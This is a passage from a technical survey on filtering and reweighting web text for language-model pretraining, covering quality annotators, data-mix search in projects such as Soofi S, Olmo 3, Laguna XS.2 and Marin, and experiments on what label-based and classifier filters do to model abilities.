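### Soofi S and the top tenth of a German crawl

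*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that used propella-1's labels. The paper's model, Soofi S, has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 27 trillion tokens. Its team includes developers of both propella-1 and JQL.

The Soofi S team used the two annotators to select text for different stages of training. For the first 20 trillion tokens, the German web text included the top tenth of HPLT 3.0 by JQL's educational score. For the next stage, which used text of higher average quality, the team took an early version of HPLT 4 and kept the top tenth by an educational score based on propella-1. This supplied 291 billion tokens, or 4.6% of the text assembled for that stage. propella-1's label for educational value has only five levels, so the label alone is unlikely to mark off exactly a tenth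 of the pages. The team presumably used further information to rank pages with the same label, but the report doesn't explain how.

One ablation does isolate the choice between the annotators. Before the main run, Droste and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each of 12 mixtures of 100 billion tokens, changing only the non-English text. Two of the mixtures had the same share of every source and differed only in whether the original scores or propella-1 had selected the top tenth of the German HPLT pages. The team measured accuracy on standard tests and bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, for which lower is better:

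| Measure | Original filter | propella-1 filter |
|---|---|---|
| English bits per byte | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| German bits per byte | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| English accuracy | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| German accuracy | 67.4% | 67.3% |

Droste and colleagues conclude that the original filter is preferable in this setting, but the evidence is weak. The team trained only one model on each mixture, and the differences are so small that chance could explain them. The filtered pages also made up only 3% of the training tokens, so neither filter was likely to affect the results much. The safest reading is that the test found no clear advantage for either annotator.

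The ablation can't show whether filtering with propella-1 is better than not filtering, because none of the 12 mixtures contained unfiltered pages from the German crawl. It also doesn't show whether a tenth is the right share to keep. One mixture used the top fifth and did worse than the original, but it also left out the German PDFs and newspapers. Soofi S's results can't isolate the filter's effect either, because the stage that used propella-1's scores also introduced a newer crawl and a large amount of translated German text.

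## Balancing what the filter keeps

A filter evaluates each document separately and rarely keeps the same share of every kind of text. Filtering therefore changes the mix of topics, text types and languages in the whole collection a model learns from, as well as the average quality.

Suppose a corpus consists of reference pages, news and forum pages, and a filter keeps half of the reference pages but far less of the rest:

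| Class | Share of the corpus | Retention rate | Share after filtering | Weight that restores the original share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 50% | 47.6% | 0.42 |
| News | 50% | 10% | 23.8% | 2.1 |
| Forum | 30% | 20% | 28.6% | 1.05 |

If class *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of the corpus and has a retention rate of *r*ᵢ, the overall retention rate is *q* = Σ *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, which is 21% here. The class then makes up *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ/*q* of the filtered corpus, and a weight of *q*/*r*ᵢ restores its original share. With a weight of 2.1, the model trains on news 2.1 times as often as it would if the developer sampled the filtered pages evenly.

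Every removal in this example could be right, perhaps because 90% of the news pages were thin copies of agency reports, but the model would still train on much less text about elections, courts and sport. Filtering can also shift the balance between languages. If a corpus is half Finnish and half Swedish, and a limit on commercial bias keeps 60% of the Finnish pages and 30% of the Swedish ones, the filtered corpus is two thirds Finnish.

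### How quality filters change topics and formats

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer to measure such shifts. It labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. They trained its 140-million-parameter labelling models on a million labels from a small Llama model and then on 80,000 from a much larger one. The normalised mutual information between topic and format was about 0.10, so the two labels are largely independent.

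The team compared a corpus of 200 billion tokens with the parts of it that two quality filters selected. FineWeb-Edu's annotator and Li and colleagues' fastText classifier both increased the shares of science, health, history and politics, and of tutorials and academic writing. The fastText classifier kept much more text about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu's annotator did, and more comment sections and creative writing.

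Wettig and colleagues then tested how much of each filter's benefit came from this shift alone. They copied the filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each class. They also tried the reverse, setting a mix of their own and using the filter to choose the best pages within each class. For each dataset, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests, on which a model trained on the unfiltered corpus scored 51.6%:

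| How the team selected pages | FineWeb-Edu's annotator | fastText classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| Filter's mix, with random pages | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Team's own mix, with the filter's best pages | 56.2% | 56.1% |

The change in the mix of topics accounts for about 84% of the gain in scores from FineWeb-Edu's annotator, but only 35% of the gain from the fastText classifier. A filter can therefore help by shifting the topics, but the best results came from choosing the mix deliberately and using the filter to compare pages of the same kind.

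### An early correction at OpenAI

In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for an image generator, which strengthened the model's bias towards men. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filters made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. A model trained on the unfiltered images already drew more men than women when asked for "a ceo", and one trained on the filtered images drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased.

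To correct this, the team trained a classifier to predict whether an image came from the original dataset or the filtered one, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier assigns an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the original dataset, images of that kind are 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common there as in the filtered one, so the image gets a weight of 4 in training. This is the weight *q*/*r*ᵢ from the example above, estimated for each image, so nobody has to define the classes in advance.

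The classifier had to be fairly weak. One that reproduced the filter exactly would assign a retention rate of 100% to every surviving image, so all of them would get the same weight and the mix would not change. OpenAI used a simple classifier that picked up broad categories, and after reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting did not recover the images that the filters had removed by mistake. The filters had removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI loosened the filters for the next version of the generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this change enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against images of women. When a filter's false alarms cause the imbalance, reducing the false alarms is better than giving extra weight to the remaining data.

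### Separate thresholds, weights and caps

A developer can restore the mix by setting a separate threshold for each class. In the example, keeping the best 21% of each class would give a corpus of the same size with the original mix, without repeating any pages. But more than half of the news would be pages the original filter rejected, and the developer would discard 58% of the reference pages that passed. That may be acceptable for a quality threshold, but not for a hard exclusion.

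Reweighting uses only pages that passed the filter, and a developer can change the weights without filtering again. However, reweighting restores only the balance between the chosen classes. If the filter keeps national newspapers and removes local ones, a weight of 2.1 for news gives the model about twice as much national news and still no local news. Similarly, if the filter removes nearly all the text about a small group of people, raising the weight of a broad class will not restore that text.

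Weights above 1 can also mean repetition, and the amount depends on the length of the training run. Suppose the original corpus had 10 trillion tokens, so that 0.5 trillion tokens of news remain. A run of 2.1 trillion tokens with the original mix would read the news 2.1 times, and a run of 6.3 trillion would read it 6.3 times. To prevent excessive repetition, a developer can limit the share *p*ⱼ of each class to

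*p*ⱼ ≤ *k* × *N*ⱼ / *T*,

where *N*ⱼ is the number of tokens available in the class, *T* is the length of the run and *k* is the maximum number of passes. With a cap of four passes, news could make up at most 4 × 0.5 / 6.3, or 32%, of the longer run.

The right cap is uncertain. Research from 2023 found that up to about four passes over a single dataset were nearly as good as new text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found a higher limit when developers mix a scarce dataset with plenty of other text. In more than 2,000 training runs, the best number of passes over the scarce part rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. They count *r* passes over *D* tokens as equivalent to

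*D* × [1 + *r*₁ (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))]

new tokens, where *r*₁ determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If *r*₁ were 5, for example, four passes would be worth 3.3 datasets of new text, but 20 passes would be worth only 5.9.

The models tested had at most 805 million parameters, and the larger ones began to overfit sooner, meaning they did worse on new text of the same kind. A cap of 20 could therefore be too high for a model hundreds of times larger.

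### Why long runs favour ranking

A strict filter causes more repetition in longer training runs. Training for 30 trillion tokens on FineWeb-Edu alone would mean going through its 1.3 trillion tokens about 23 times. The looser threshold of 2 kept 5.4 trillion tokens, which the same run would go through fewer than six times.

With ranking, the developer removes only clear junk, sorts the rest by score, and divides it into quality buckets, each with its own sampling rate. At a rate of 2, every document appears twice in the training data, and at 0.3, three documents in ten appear. The best text still appears most often, but the lower buckets add text that would otherwise be missing.

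Sedova and colleagues tested this trade-off by mixing text from different quality bands with unfiltered web text. Roughly the top 5% of documents worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1% alone (lower is better). The test text was the kind the quality classifier was trained to rate highly, so including somewhat weaker documents improved the model even on high-quality text.

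*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found evidence for strict filtering: training for up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset gave better models than one pass over the original, which was ten times larger. This held for models with up to 12.6 billion parameters, if the training settings were adjusted for repetition. But ten passes is within the range that Sedova and colleagues found useful, and the largest run had only 252 billion tokens. The single pass also covered the larger dataset evenly, so the comparison didn't test a ranked dataset in which good pages appear more often. Together, the results support strict filters for short runs and progressively looser ones as the number of passes rises above about ten.

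Selection may also be limited in what it can achieve in a long training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, argue that better selection can improve a model's final performance only if the training text differs from the text the developer wants the model to handle. Otherwise, it only gets the model to the same performance sooner. Developers can check for a difference by taking a model trained on uncurated text and comparing its loss on that text with its loss on the target text. If this argument is right, they need to decide what the model is for before they can judge a mix.

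### Choosing a target mix

The original mix reflects what people publish and what a crawler finds, so it is not necessarily the best mix for training a model. It was a sensible target for OpenAI, which wanted to undo a filter's side effects. A developer who wants a more capable model may need a different mix, depending on the capability. When Wettig and colleagues searched for good mixes, the ones they found for MMLU gave more weight to science, history and health, while those for HellaSwag gave more weight to home and hobbies, fashion, and tutorials.

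Developers can search for a mix by training many small models. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested the steps of this method while developing Olmo 3. They trained models with 30 million parameters on different mixes and measured each model's bits per byte on a set of tasks. For each task *i*, they then fitted a formula that predicts the result from the vector of shares *p*:

*f*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ · *p*).

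The numbers in *A*ᵢ show how much each class helps or hurts the task. A program then finds the mix with the best average prediction, subject to a cap on repetition.

The rankings of mixes from these small models correlated at about 0.90 with those from models with 1 billion parameters. For models with only 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. The team recommends at least 3(*m* + 1) small runs for *m* classes. In a test with 64 classes, learned mixes improved results by about 12% over the original mix.

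The mix with the best predicted score did not produce the best larger model, because the predictions contain errors. Adding a penalty for moving far from the original mix improved the results.

*Olmo 3* divided its web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, making 480 groups. By the rule above, learning a weight for every group would take more than 1,400 small runs. *Olmo 3* instead learned weights for the topics and used a separate rule to repeat text from the higher tiers, with a cap of roughly four to seven passes. Across all sources, code made up 1.5% of the available tokens and 6.9% of the training mix.

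A learned mix is optimized only for what the tests measure, so a language or subject with no test can easily lose its share of the data. Simpler methods are also hard to beat. In *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), none of the existing methods consistently did better than stratified sampling, which takes the same amount from each group.

Small runs can also mislead because they hardly repeat scarce text. In the news example, a test run one hundredth as long as the 6.3-trillion-token run would include only about 6% of the news, with no repeats, so it could not show the effect of training on it six times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with mixtures of Wikipedia articles and web pages. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mix in a run one sixteenth as long differed from the best mix in the full run by 85 percentage points.

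Their solution is to shrink the datasets along with the run. If a full run of *T* tokens takes a share *h* from a dataset of *n* tokens, it makes *Th*/*n* passes over that dataset. Dividing both *T* and *n* by 16 leaves the number of passes unchanged. Shrinking the datasets reduced the error to 10 percentage points, but increased it for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Extrapolating from three or four run lengths without shrinking the datasets was often just as accurate, but its test runs used 44% to 94% as many tokens as the full run.

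### Poolside's Laguna XS.2

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which develops coding models, switched from filtering to ranking between M.1 and the later XS.2. For M.1, Poolside used a strict web filter and chose the data mix by hand. It found that M.1 trained on some of the best datasets too many times and that the mix divided the training tokens poorly between sources. XS.2 has 33.4 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Both models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones.

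For XS.2, the team first defined what makes a web page useful. It gave sample pages separate scores from 0 to 5 for noise and information, because a page full of menus can still contain something worth learning. It then placed each page on a scale from useless to flawless. The team spent most of its effort on the low end of this scale, separating junk from pages that were merely untidy.

A single quality score proved too coarse and hard to predict, so the team labelled the pages with propella. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds labels that vary together, to choose properties that did not repeat each other, and combined them into one score. Poolside lists the properties as content quality, educational value, information density, content integrity, content ratio and commercial bias.

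The score is used to remove 25.8% of web samples and rank the rest. By comparison, FineWeb-Edu's threshold removed 92%. Poolside reports that its new method recovered about 34% of the high-quality documents that its older rules and word-based classifiers had excluded. If the new score was used to judge which documents were high-quality, this figure measures how much the two methods disagree but doesn't establish which is right.

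The team divided the ranked pages into buckets by comparing pairs of documents from either side of a possible boundary, without knowing which side each came from. It placed boundaries where the difference in value was noticeable. The buckets therefore vary in size, unlike Olmo 3's tiers, which each cover 5% of the ranking. The team sampled each lower bucket at a lower rate, and most of the sampled documents come from the higher buckets.

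A combined score gives unusual pages a better chance of being kept. The garage's van report would fail a strict threshold for educational value, but its good writing and complete text would probably put it in a middle bucket, where it might be used for training. A combined score can also keep a page with heavy advertising if the page is well written and informative. Content safety and personal data are not among the listed properties, so they would need separate rules.

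The ranking determines which web pages go into the training data, but not the total amount of web text. To set that amount, Poolside trained about 60 small models on different mixes of more than 50 groups of data. Chen and colleagues' rule for Olmix would require at least 153 runs for 50 groups. Poolside may have needed fewer because it used larger test models and searched only near its hand-made mix, but its estimates for the smallest groups are probably rough.

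In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the learned mix raised scores by 43% on HumanEval+, a coding test, and by 41% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores fell by 6.8% on the harder part of ARC and by 1.3% on HellaSwag. This is a reasonable trade-off for a coding model, but a general assistant might need a different mix. In the final mix, 30.6% of the tokens were raw code and 25.2% were web text. The team also used language models to rephrase documents from small, high-quality datasets, so that XS.2 could train on the same information in new words instead of on repeated copies.

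That test supports the learned mix but not the ranking of web pages. Poolside says smaller experiments confirmed the problems with its strict filter, but gives no figures. Comparing M.1 with XS.2 would not show whether the ranking helps either, because the two models also differ in size, design and synthetic data.

### Marin's Datakit

Marin, the open project whose 18.71 billion documents Held describes, used small training runs to set weights for topic and quality together. Its pipeline, Datakit, combines 152 open datasets. It removes duplicates and text that matches test questions, then sorts the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands.

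A program forms the topics by grouping documents with similar embeddings, so nobody had to write definitions for them. The tools that Marin (2026) published contain 5,000 small clusters, merged into the 40 topics. Grouping documents this way may miss differences in text type. When Wettig and colleagues clustered web pages in a similar way, the clusters matched the pages' topics much better than their formats (with a normalised mutual information of 0.46 against 0.13). Datakit partly compensates by setting the boundaries between quality bands separately for code, prose and mathematics.

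The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixes of the 200 buckets. It chose the final mix using a regression that estimates benchmark scores from the bucket weights. Chen and colleagues' rule would call for 603 runs, so Marin had far more than it needed if its regression requires no more data than theirs. Because each bucket has its own weight, the mix can also include more low-quality text on topics where the regression predicts it helps and less on others, which a single quality threshold cannot do.

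Marin used the pipeline for its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, and that the team changed the data mix during the run. The mix can't be judged by the model's training loss, because some text is easier to predict. Dial notes that an earlier Marin model had a lower loss partly because it was trained on more code. To measure the effect of the mix weights, Marin would have to train models on the learned mix and on the original mix, and compare them on the same tests.

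## What filtering on quality labels does to a model's abilities

Idahl and colleagues released propella-1 before testing whether filtering with its labels improves a trained model, and they named this as their most important limitation. The teams behind Soofi S and Laguna XS.2 later used the labels, but neither published results that isolate the benefit of filtering with them. The best evidence on filtering with several labels therefore comes from other annotators.

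### Amazon's search for a filter

Varshney and colleagues tested whether they could use labels to find good training text that a single quality score had missed. Conventional training mixes draw mainly on bucket 200, the top tier of Amazon's quality ranking. They worked with the second tier, buckets 191 to 199, and a third tier, buckets 150 to 190, which has about five times as much text as the second.

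Testing every combination of values for the 14 labelled properties would take thousands of training runs, so the team searched in two passes. In the first, it filtered the second tier on one label at a time and trained two models on each selection, using 42.8 billion tokens per model. Models did well when trained on text that was evergreen, technically correct, written for readers with at least a high-school education, or that applied knowledge or explained a procedure. Text without reasoning gave bad results, and text that was mostly time-sensitive harmed maths the most. Text classed as analysing or evaluating in Bloom's categories also gave worse results than the unfiltered tier, although many developers would expect it to be valuable.

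In the second pass, the team built 12 filters, mostly from the five strongest labels, and tested them at the same scale. The filter that did best on average keeps only documents that are completely evergreen, require at least a high-school education and show at least intermediate reasoning. It keeps 10.3% of the second tier. Without the evergreen condition, it would keep 33.5%, but the loss on Minerva-Math, a set of hard maths problems, would be 31.4 points higher.

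The team then tested this filter at several scales, training models on 13.8 to 56.6 billion tokens. At the largest scale, filtering improved the second tier by 12.1% on reasoning (two maths tests), 9.5% on coding and 2.0% on knowledge (MMLU).

These percentages are reductions in answer loss, not increases in the share of questions answered correctly. Answer loss measures how improbable the correct answer is according to the model. The usual formula is

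answer loss = −Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | question, earlier answer tokens).

Answer loss is useful in small experiments because it can reveal progress before accuracy changes. Suppose the correct answer is a single token, and its probability rises from 10% to 20%. The loss falls by 30%, from 2.30 to 1.61, but if a wrong answer has a probability of 50%, the model still gives the wrong answer. Answer loss also falls when a model learns the style of the reference solutions. Tutorials and question-and-answer forums make up 36% of the evergreen text in the second tier, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that format.

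The next table compares each tier with the unfiltered top tier. The figures follow from the team's published results at the largest scale, and a negative number means a lower loss, which is better:

| Training text | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Second tier, unfiltered | +6% | −5% |
| Second tier, filtered | −7% | −14% |
| Third tier, unfiltered | +49% | +10% |
| Third tier, filtered | +16% | −12% |

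The filtered second tier beats the unfiltered top tier on both coding and reasoning. The second tier was already about 5% better on coding before filtering, so the filter accounts for only about two thirds of its lead there. The filtered third tier also beats the top tier on coding, but remains well behind on reasoning.

The comparison also favours the second tier because the team filtered only that tier. If the buckets are equal in size, the filter keeps about one bucket's worth of text out of nine buckets. Keeping only evergreen text improved the top tier as well. The experiment therefore shows that the labels contain useful information missing from Amazon's quality score, but not that developers should prefer the second tier to the top one.

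### The cost in factual knowledge

The filtered second tier still had a 4% higher loss on MMLU than the unfiltered top tier. MMLU covers law, social science and history as well as mathematics, and a filter that favours worked problems removes many pages that simply state facts. Varshney and colleagues found that broader filters generally did better on it. Strictness is only part of the explanation, though, as these four filters show:

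| Conditions | Share kept | Change in MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or procedural; at least high-school level; evergreen | 9.0% | +5.8% |
| Applied or procedural; evergreen | 10.8% | +5.4% |
| At least high-school level; at least intermediate reasoning; evergreen | 10.3% | −1.8% |
| Applied, procedural or at least high-school level; evergreen | 23.3% | −4.3% |

The second and third filters keep almost the same amount of text, but one lowers MMLU scores and the other raises them. The filters that lower scores accept only pages that apply knowledge or explain how to do something, which excludes even a good encyclopedia article on a constitution. Keeping only culturally universal text also lowered MMLU scores slightly, probably because it removed local law and history.

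Varshney and colleagues suggest using broad filters early in training, when the model is acquiring knowledge, and strict ones later to improve reasoning. They did not test this schedule.

The team also tested a softer version of the evergreen filter, which raised the share of evergreen text from 33% to 75%. It reduced the loss on Minerva-Math by 7.8%, compared with 11.8% for purely evergreen text. The team concludes that even a little time-sensitive text harms mathematical reasoning. But the softer filter produced 63% of the possible increase in evergreen text and 66% of the gain, as one would expect if the benefit grew in proportion to the share of evergreen text. A developer who wants a model to know about current affairs could therefore keep some news and still get most of the improvement. None of the five tests measures knowledge of recent events, so they can't show what a model loses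 when a developer removes all the news.

### Essential-Web by domain

For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI tested whether datasets selected by simple queries on its labels could match those that other teams had built for particular subjects. It trained two 2.3-billion-parameter models on 320 billion tokens each, one on general web text and the other on an equal mix of web text and Python code. It then trained the appropriate model for another 80 billion tokens on each dataset, while reducing the learning rate to zero.

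The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Labels and classifier" means the team also used an existing quality classifier, FineMath's for maths and Li and colleagues' for the other subjects. The general web text is Li and colleagues' dataset, which their classifier had already filtered.

| Test | Labels alone | Labels and classifier | Rival dataset | General web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 21.3 | 22.4 | 26.4 (FineMath 3+) | 4.8 |
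| MATH (harder maths) | 11.0 | 11.5 | 11.7 (FineMath 3+) | 4.4 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 27.4 | 28.7 | 26.2 (OpenCoder) | 28.0 |
| MMLU, computer science | 29.0 | 47.0 | 27.7 (OpenCoder) | 32.0 |
| Average of five medical tests | 37.0 | 40.4 | 35.5 (TheBlueScrubs) | 37.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 29.1 | 34.5 | 26.7 (FineWeb-Edu) | 27.7 |

The labels worked well for maths. Selecting documents with a query on the labels raised the GSM8K score from 4.8% to 21.3%, ahead of two other maths datasets, OpenWebMath (14.6%) and MegaMath (9.8%). The result still fell short of FineMath 3+, whose developers had re-extracted the text with software designed for mathematics and aimed their classifier at high-school and early undergraduate material. Filtering by label can't restore formulas lost in the original extraction. A strict subject filter may also be too narrow, because Essential-Web's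 scheme labels only 62% of FineMath 3+ as mathematics, and much of the rest is physics and economics.

The team reports a 14.3% improvement on code over the best earlier dataset, but this comes almost entirely from the computer science part of MMLU, which has about 300 questions. On the two tests that require writing code, every dataset scored within the margin of error.

In computer science and medicine, using the labels alone gave slightly worse results than general web text. Combining the labels with Li and colleagues' classifier produced large gains that neither produced alone. This fits Wettig and colleagues' finding that models do best when developers choose the subjects deliberately and use a quality filter within them.

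Some low MMLU scores are hard to interpret because guessing gives 25%. A model that scores 29% may have learned the subject but not how to answer multiple-choice questions, so the rise to 47% could partly reflect learning the format.

### Grading clusters instead of documents

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) groups pages by the similarity of their embeddings and assigns each group a quality score, instead of training an annotator. The groups form a tree, with large, mixed groups at the top and small groups of similar pages at the bottom.

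Starting at the top of the cluster tree, the method samples up to 100 pages from a cluster and has Gemini 2.5 Flash grade them from 0 to 5. It keeps the whole cluster if the average grade is clearly high and discards it if the average is clearly low. Otherwise, it repeats the process on the smaller clusters below it.

The team proved that the method needs few grades if the tree contains clusters that are almost entirely good or bad. With *N* graded pages per cluster and *K* clusters in the final division, each cluster's estimated quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within

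√( log(1.3*K*/*δ*) / *N* )

of its true quality, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 100 grades, 1,000 clusters and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 0.32. That is too wide to be useful with the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 that the team set for the educational rubric, so in practice it used a less cautious estimate.

To test the filter, the team trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 172 billion tokens. It drew the text from FineWeb, C4 and The Pile, an older mixed dataset, and averaged results over eight tasks. Filtering improved scores by 1 to 5% in relative terms. These are the accuracies of the 4-billion-parameter model on four of the tasks, using text from FineWeb:

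| Filter | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 71.1% | 63.1% | 78.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu's annotator | 48.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% | 78.2% |
| Tree, with FineWeb-Edu's rubric | 47.3% | 70.7% | 62.3% | 79.6% |
| Tree, with a general rubric | 45.5% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 79.7% |

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's annotator gave the highest score on ARC, the school science test, but lowered scores on the three common-sense tests. Filtering with the general rubric, which gives credit for clear language and everyday facts as well as specialised knowledge, improved all four scores. The two rubrics gave similar average scores across tasks.

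Busa-Fekete and colleagues call their comparison with FineWeb-Edu inconclusive because Llama 3 supplied the grades for FineWeb-Edu and the newer Gemini supplied those for the tree. The tree's advantage could therefore come from better grades or from clustering. Training an annotator with FineWeb-Edu's design on Gemini's grades would separate the two explanations.

Part of the reported gains may also come from chance, or from some difference between the training runs other than the filtering. C4 contains 173 billion tokens, so a 172-billion-token selection would leave out less than 1% of it. Yet the 4-billion-parameter model's ARC score on C4 rose from 35.8% to 39.2% with the tree and FineWeb-Edu's rubric. The improvement on FineWeb is more credible because the filter had 4.13 trillion tokens to choose from.

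### Combining many scores

More labels don't automatically make a better filter. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, gave each document in a 627-billion-token corpus 25 scores, including educational value, reasoning, readability, advertising and simple word counts. They compared ways of combining these scores by training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion selected tokens and averaging its accuracy over eight tests:

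| How the team selected text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 43.8% |
| At random, with twice as many tokens | 45.7% |
| Best single score (educational value) | 46.2% |
| Plain average of all 25 scores | 44.7% |
| High values on all four of the team's new scores | 45.2% |
| Learned weights for all 25 scores | 47.0% |

Filtering on a plain average of the scores did worse than filtering on the best single score, because the average weighted weak signals as heavily as strong ones. Requiring high values on all four new scores also did worse than using readability alone (45.9%), because one low score could exclude an otherwise useful document.

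To learn the weights, the team trained several hundred tiny models, each on text chosen with a different random set of weights. It then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss from the weights, and used that regression to search for better weights. Educational value received the largest weight, at 5.6%, and writing style only 0.05%. Writing style is still a useful signal, because selecting on it alone raised accuracy to 45.8%. Its low weight more likely means the other scores already contain most of the same information.

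The learned weights beat the best single score by only 0.85 points, and scoring the corpus took 1.4 times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, developers can reuse the scores, and scoring adds proportionally less computation for larger models. It took only 17% as much computation as training a 3.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

*DataMan* (2025) also reports gains from multiple ratings. Its annotator rates documents for quality and identifies their subject, and its developers sampled highly rated text while keeping subjects balanced. Models trained on this text improved at language modelling, new tasks and following instructions. The study also found that perplexity was a poor substitute for any of its quality ratings.

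### What a quality classifier selects

Higher test scores don't prove that a filter has found better text in general. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*) studied classifiers that, like Li and colleagues', learn from a small set of good documents. Many developers assume that such a classifier selects pages resembling those documents, in which case a model trained on the selected pages should get better at predicting the good documents.

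The team trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected by increasingly strict filters. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier part of ARC. But for most sets of good documents, the models' loss on those documents fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

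The explanation lies in what the classifier compares. An ideal classifier ranks a page *x* by the ratio

*p*(*x* | good documents) / *p*(*x* | ordinary web).

Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good documents and 1% of the web, and another makes up 1% of the good documents and 0.1% of the web. The first kind is twice as common among the good documents as the second, but the classifier scores the second higher because its share of the good documents is 10 times its share of the web, compared with 2 times for the first. The classifier therefore selects pages that are unlike the ordinary web, which also removes a lot of noise.

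Nait Saada and colleagues then built a large set of good documents by taking the top 20% of a web corpus. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. When they instead used the set to train a new classifier, and trained a model on the top 1% of the corpus selected by that classifier, accuracy rose to 53.8%. Filtering again therefore helped more than having plenty of supposedly good text.

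The researchers also proposed a stricter test of quality, in which a model trained on cleaner text should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. Datasets with different proportions of scrambled documents mostly passed the test, but datasets ranked by the quality classifier did not. The researchers concluded that the classifier's ranking mainly reflects style and subject, and matches common benchmarks better than it matches a general notion of quality. They recommended using filters to remove bad text rather than to select a small, excellent subset.

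This criticism doesn't fully apply to annotators such as propella-1, because they learn from rubric-based labels and the ratio doesn't explain their choices. But their developers often judge filters with the same kinds of test. If a filter selects science tutorials and the resulting model scores higher on science questions, the filter has worked for that purpose, but other abilities need separate tests.

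A quality filter's sensitivity to style does not necessarily make it choose worse training text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the pages whose scores rose after rewriting. Other developers rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia to make them better training text, so some of the rewritten pages that pass the filter may be worth keeping. Deliberate exploitation is more worrying, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that a malicious publisher could reformat propaganda to get it past a filter.

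### From small runs to large ones

Small experiments are good at ruling out bad filters. Varshney and colleagues found that their selected filter and the unfiltered tiers ranked in the same order at every training length they tested. Zhuang and colleagues found that the datasets chosen using models with 18 million and 46 million parameters overlapped by 94.6%.

The size of a gain is harder to predict. Developers often model the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, as

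*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. A filter that lowers *E* has a lasting benefit, while one that lowers only *B* makes the model learn faster at first, but the advantage shrinks as training continues. With β = 0.3, for example, an advantage measured at 50 billion tokens would be 82% smaller at 15 trillion. Wang and colleagues describe this difference between better final performance and faster learning.

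The benefit of filtering shows signs of shrinking with longer training in these experiments. Varshney and colleagues' best filter reduced loss, averaged over five tests, by 10.8% at 42.8 billion tokens and by about 9.0% at 56.6 billion. The decline could be due to chance or to selection, because the team chose this filter for its results at the shorter length. Nait Saada and colleagues fitted the formula above to models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They predict that the benefit of training on unscrambled text will persist in larger models but apply to fewer combinations of clean and dirty text as the number of tokens grows.

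Zhuang and colleagues report that the gain over random selection grew from 1.7 points for a 3.3-billion-parameter model to 3.1 points for a 7.2-billion-parameter model. But when trained on randomly selected text, the larger model scored 52.1%, below the smaller model's 53.0%, even though it trained for longer. That suggests a problem with the larger model's training, so the wider gap is weak evidence that the benefit grows with scale. The team also compared these models only with random selection, so they did not show that selecting text with 25 scores still works better than using one score at this size.

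Experiments on small models also can't measure a filter's effect on abilities those models don't yet have. In the tree-based experiments, MMLU scores ranged from 24.5% to 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Short runs can also miss the harm from repeating a small selection many times, and Nait Saada and colleagues made their selections large enough so that no data would be repeated.

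## What filtering harmful text does to a model's knowledge and behaviour

Developers may filter out harmful text to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a weapon, or to keep it from behaving badly, for example by insulting people or agreeing to help with a crime. In experiments, filtering has reduced models' knowledge of the removed subject, although other people can often restore it. The effects on behaviour have been mixed, and in some tests filtering made behaviour worse.

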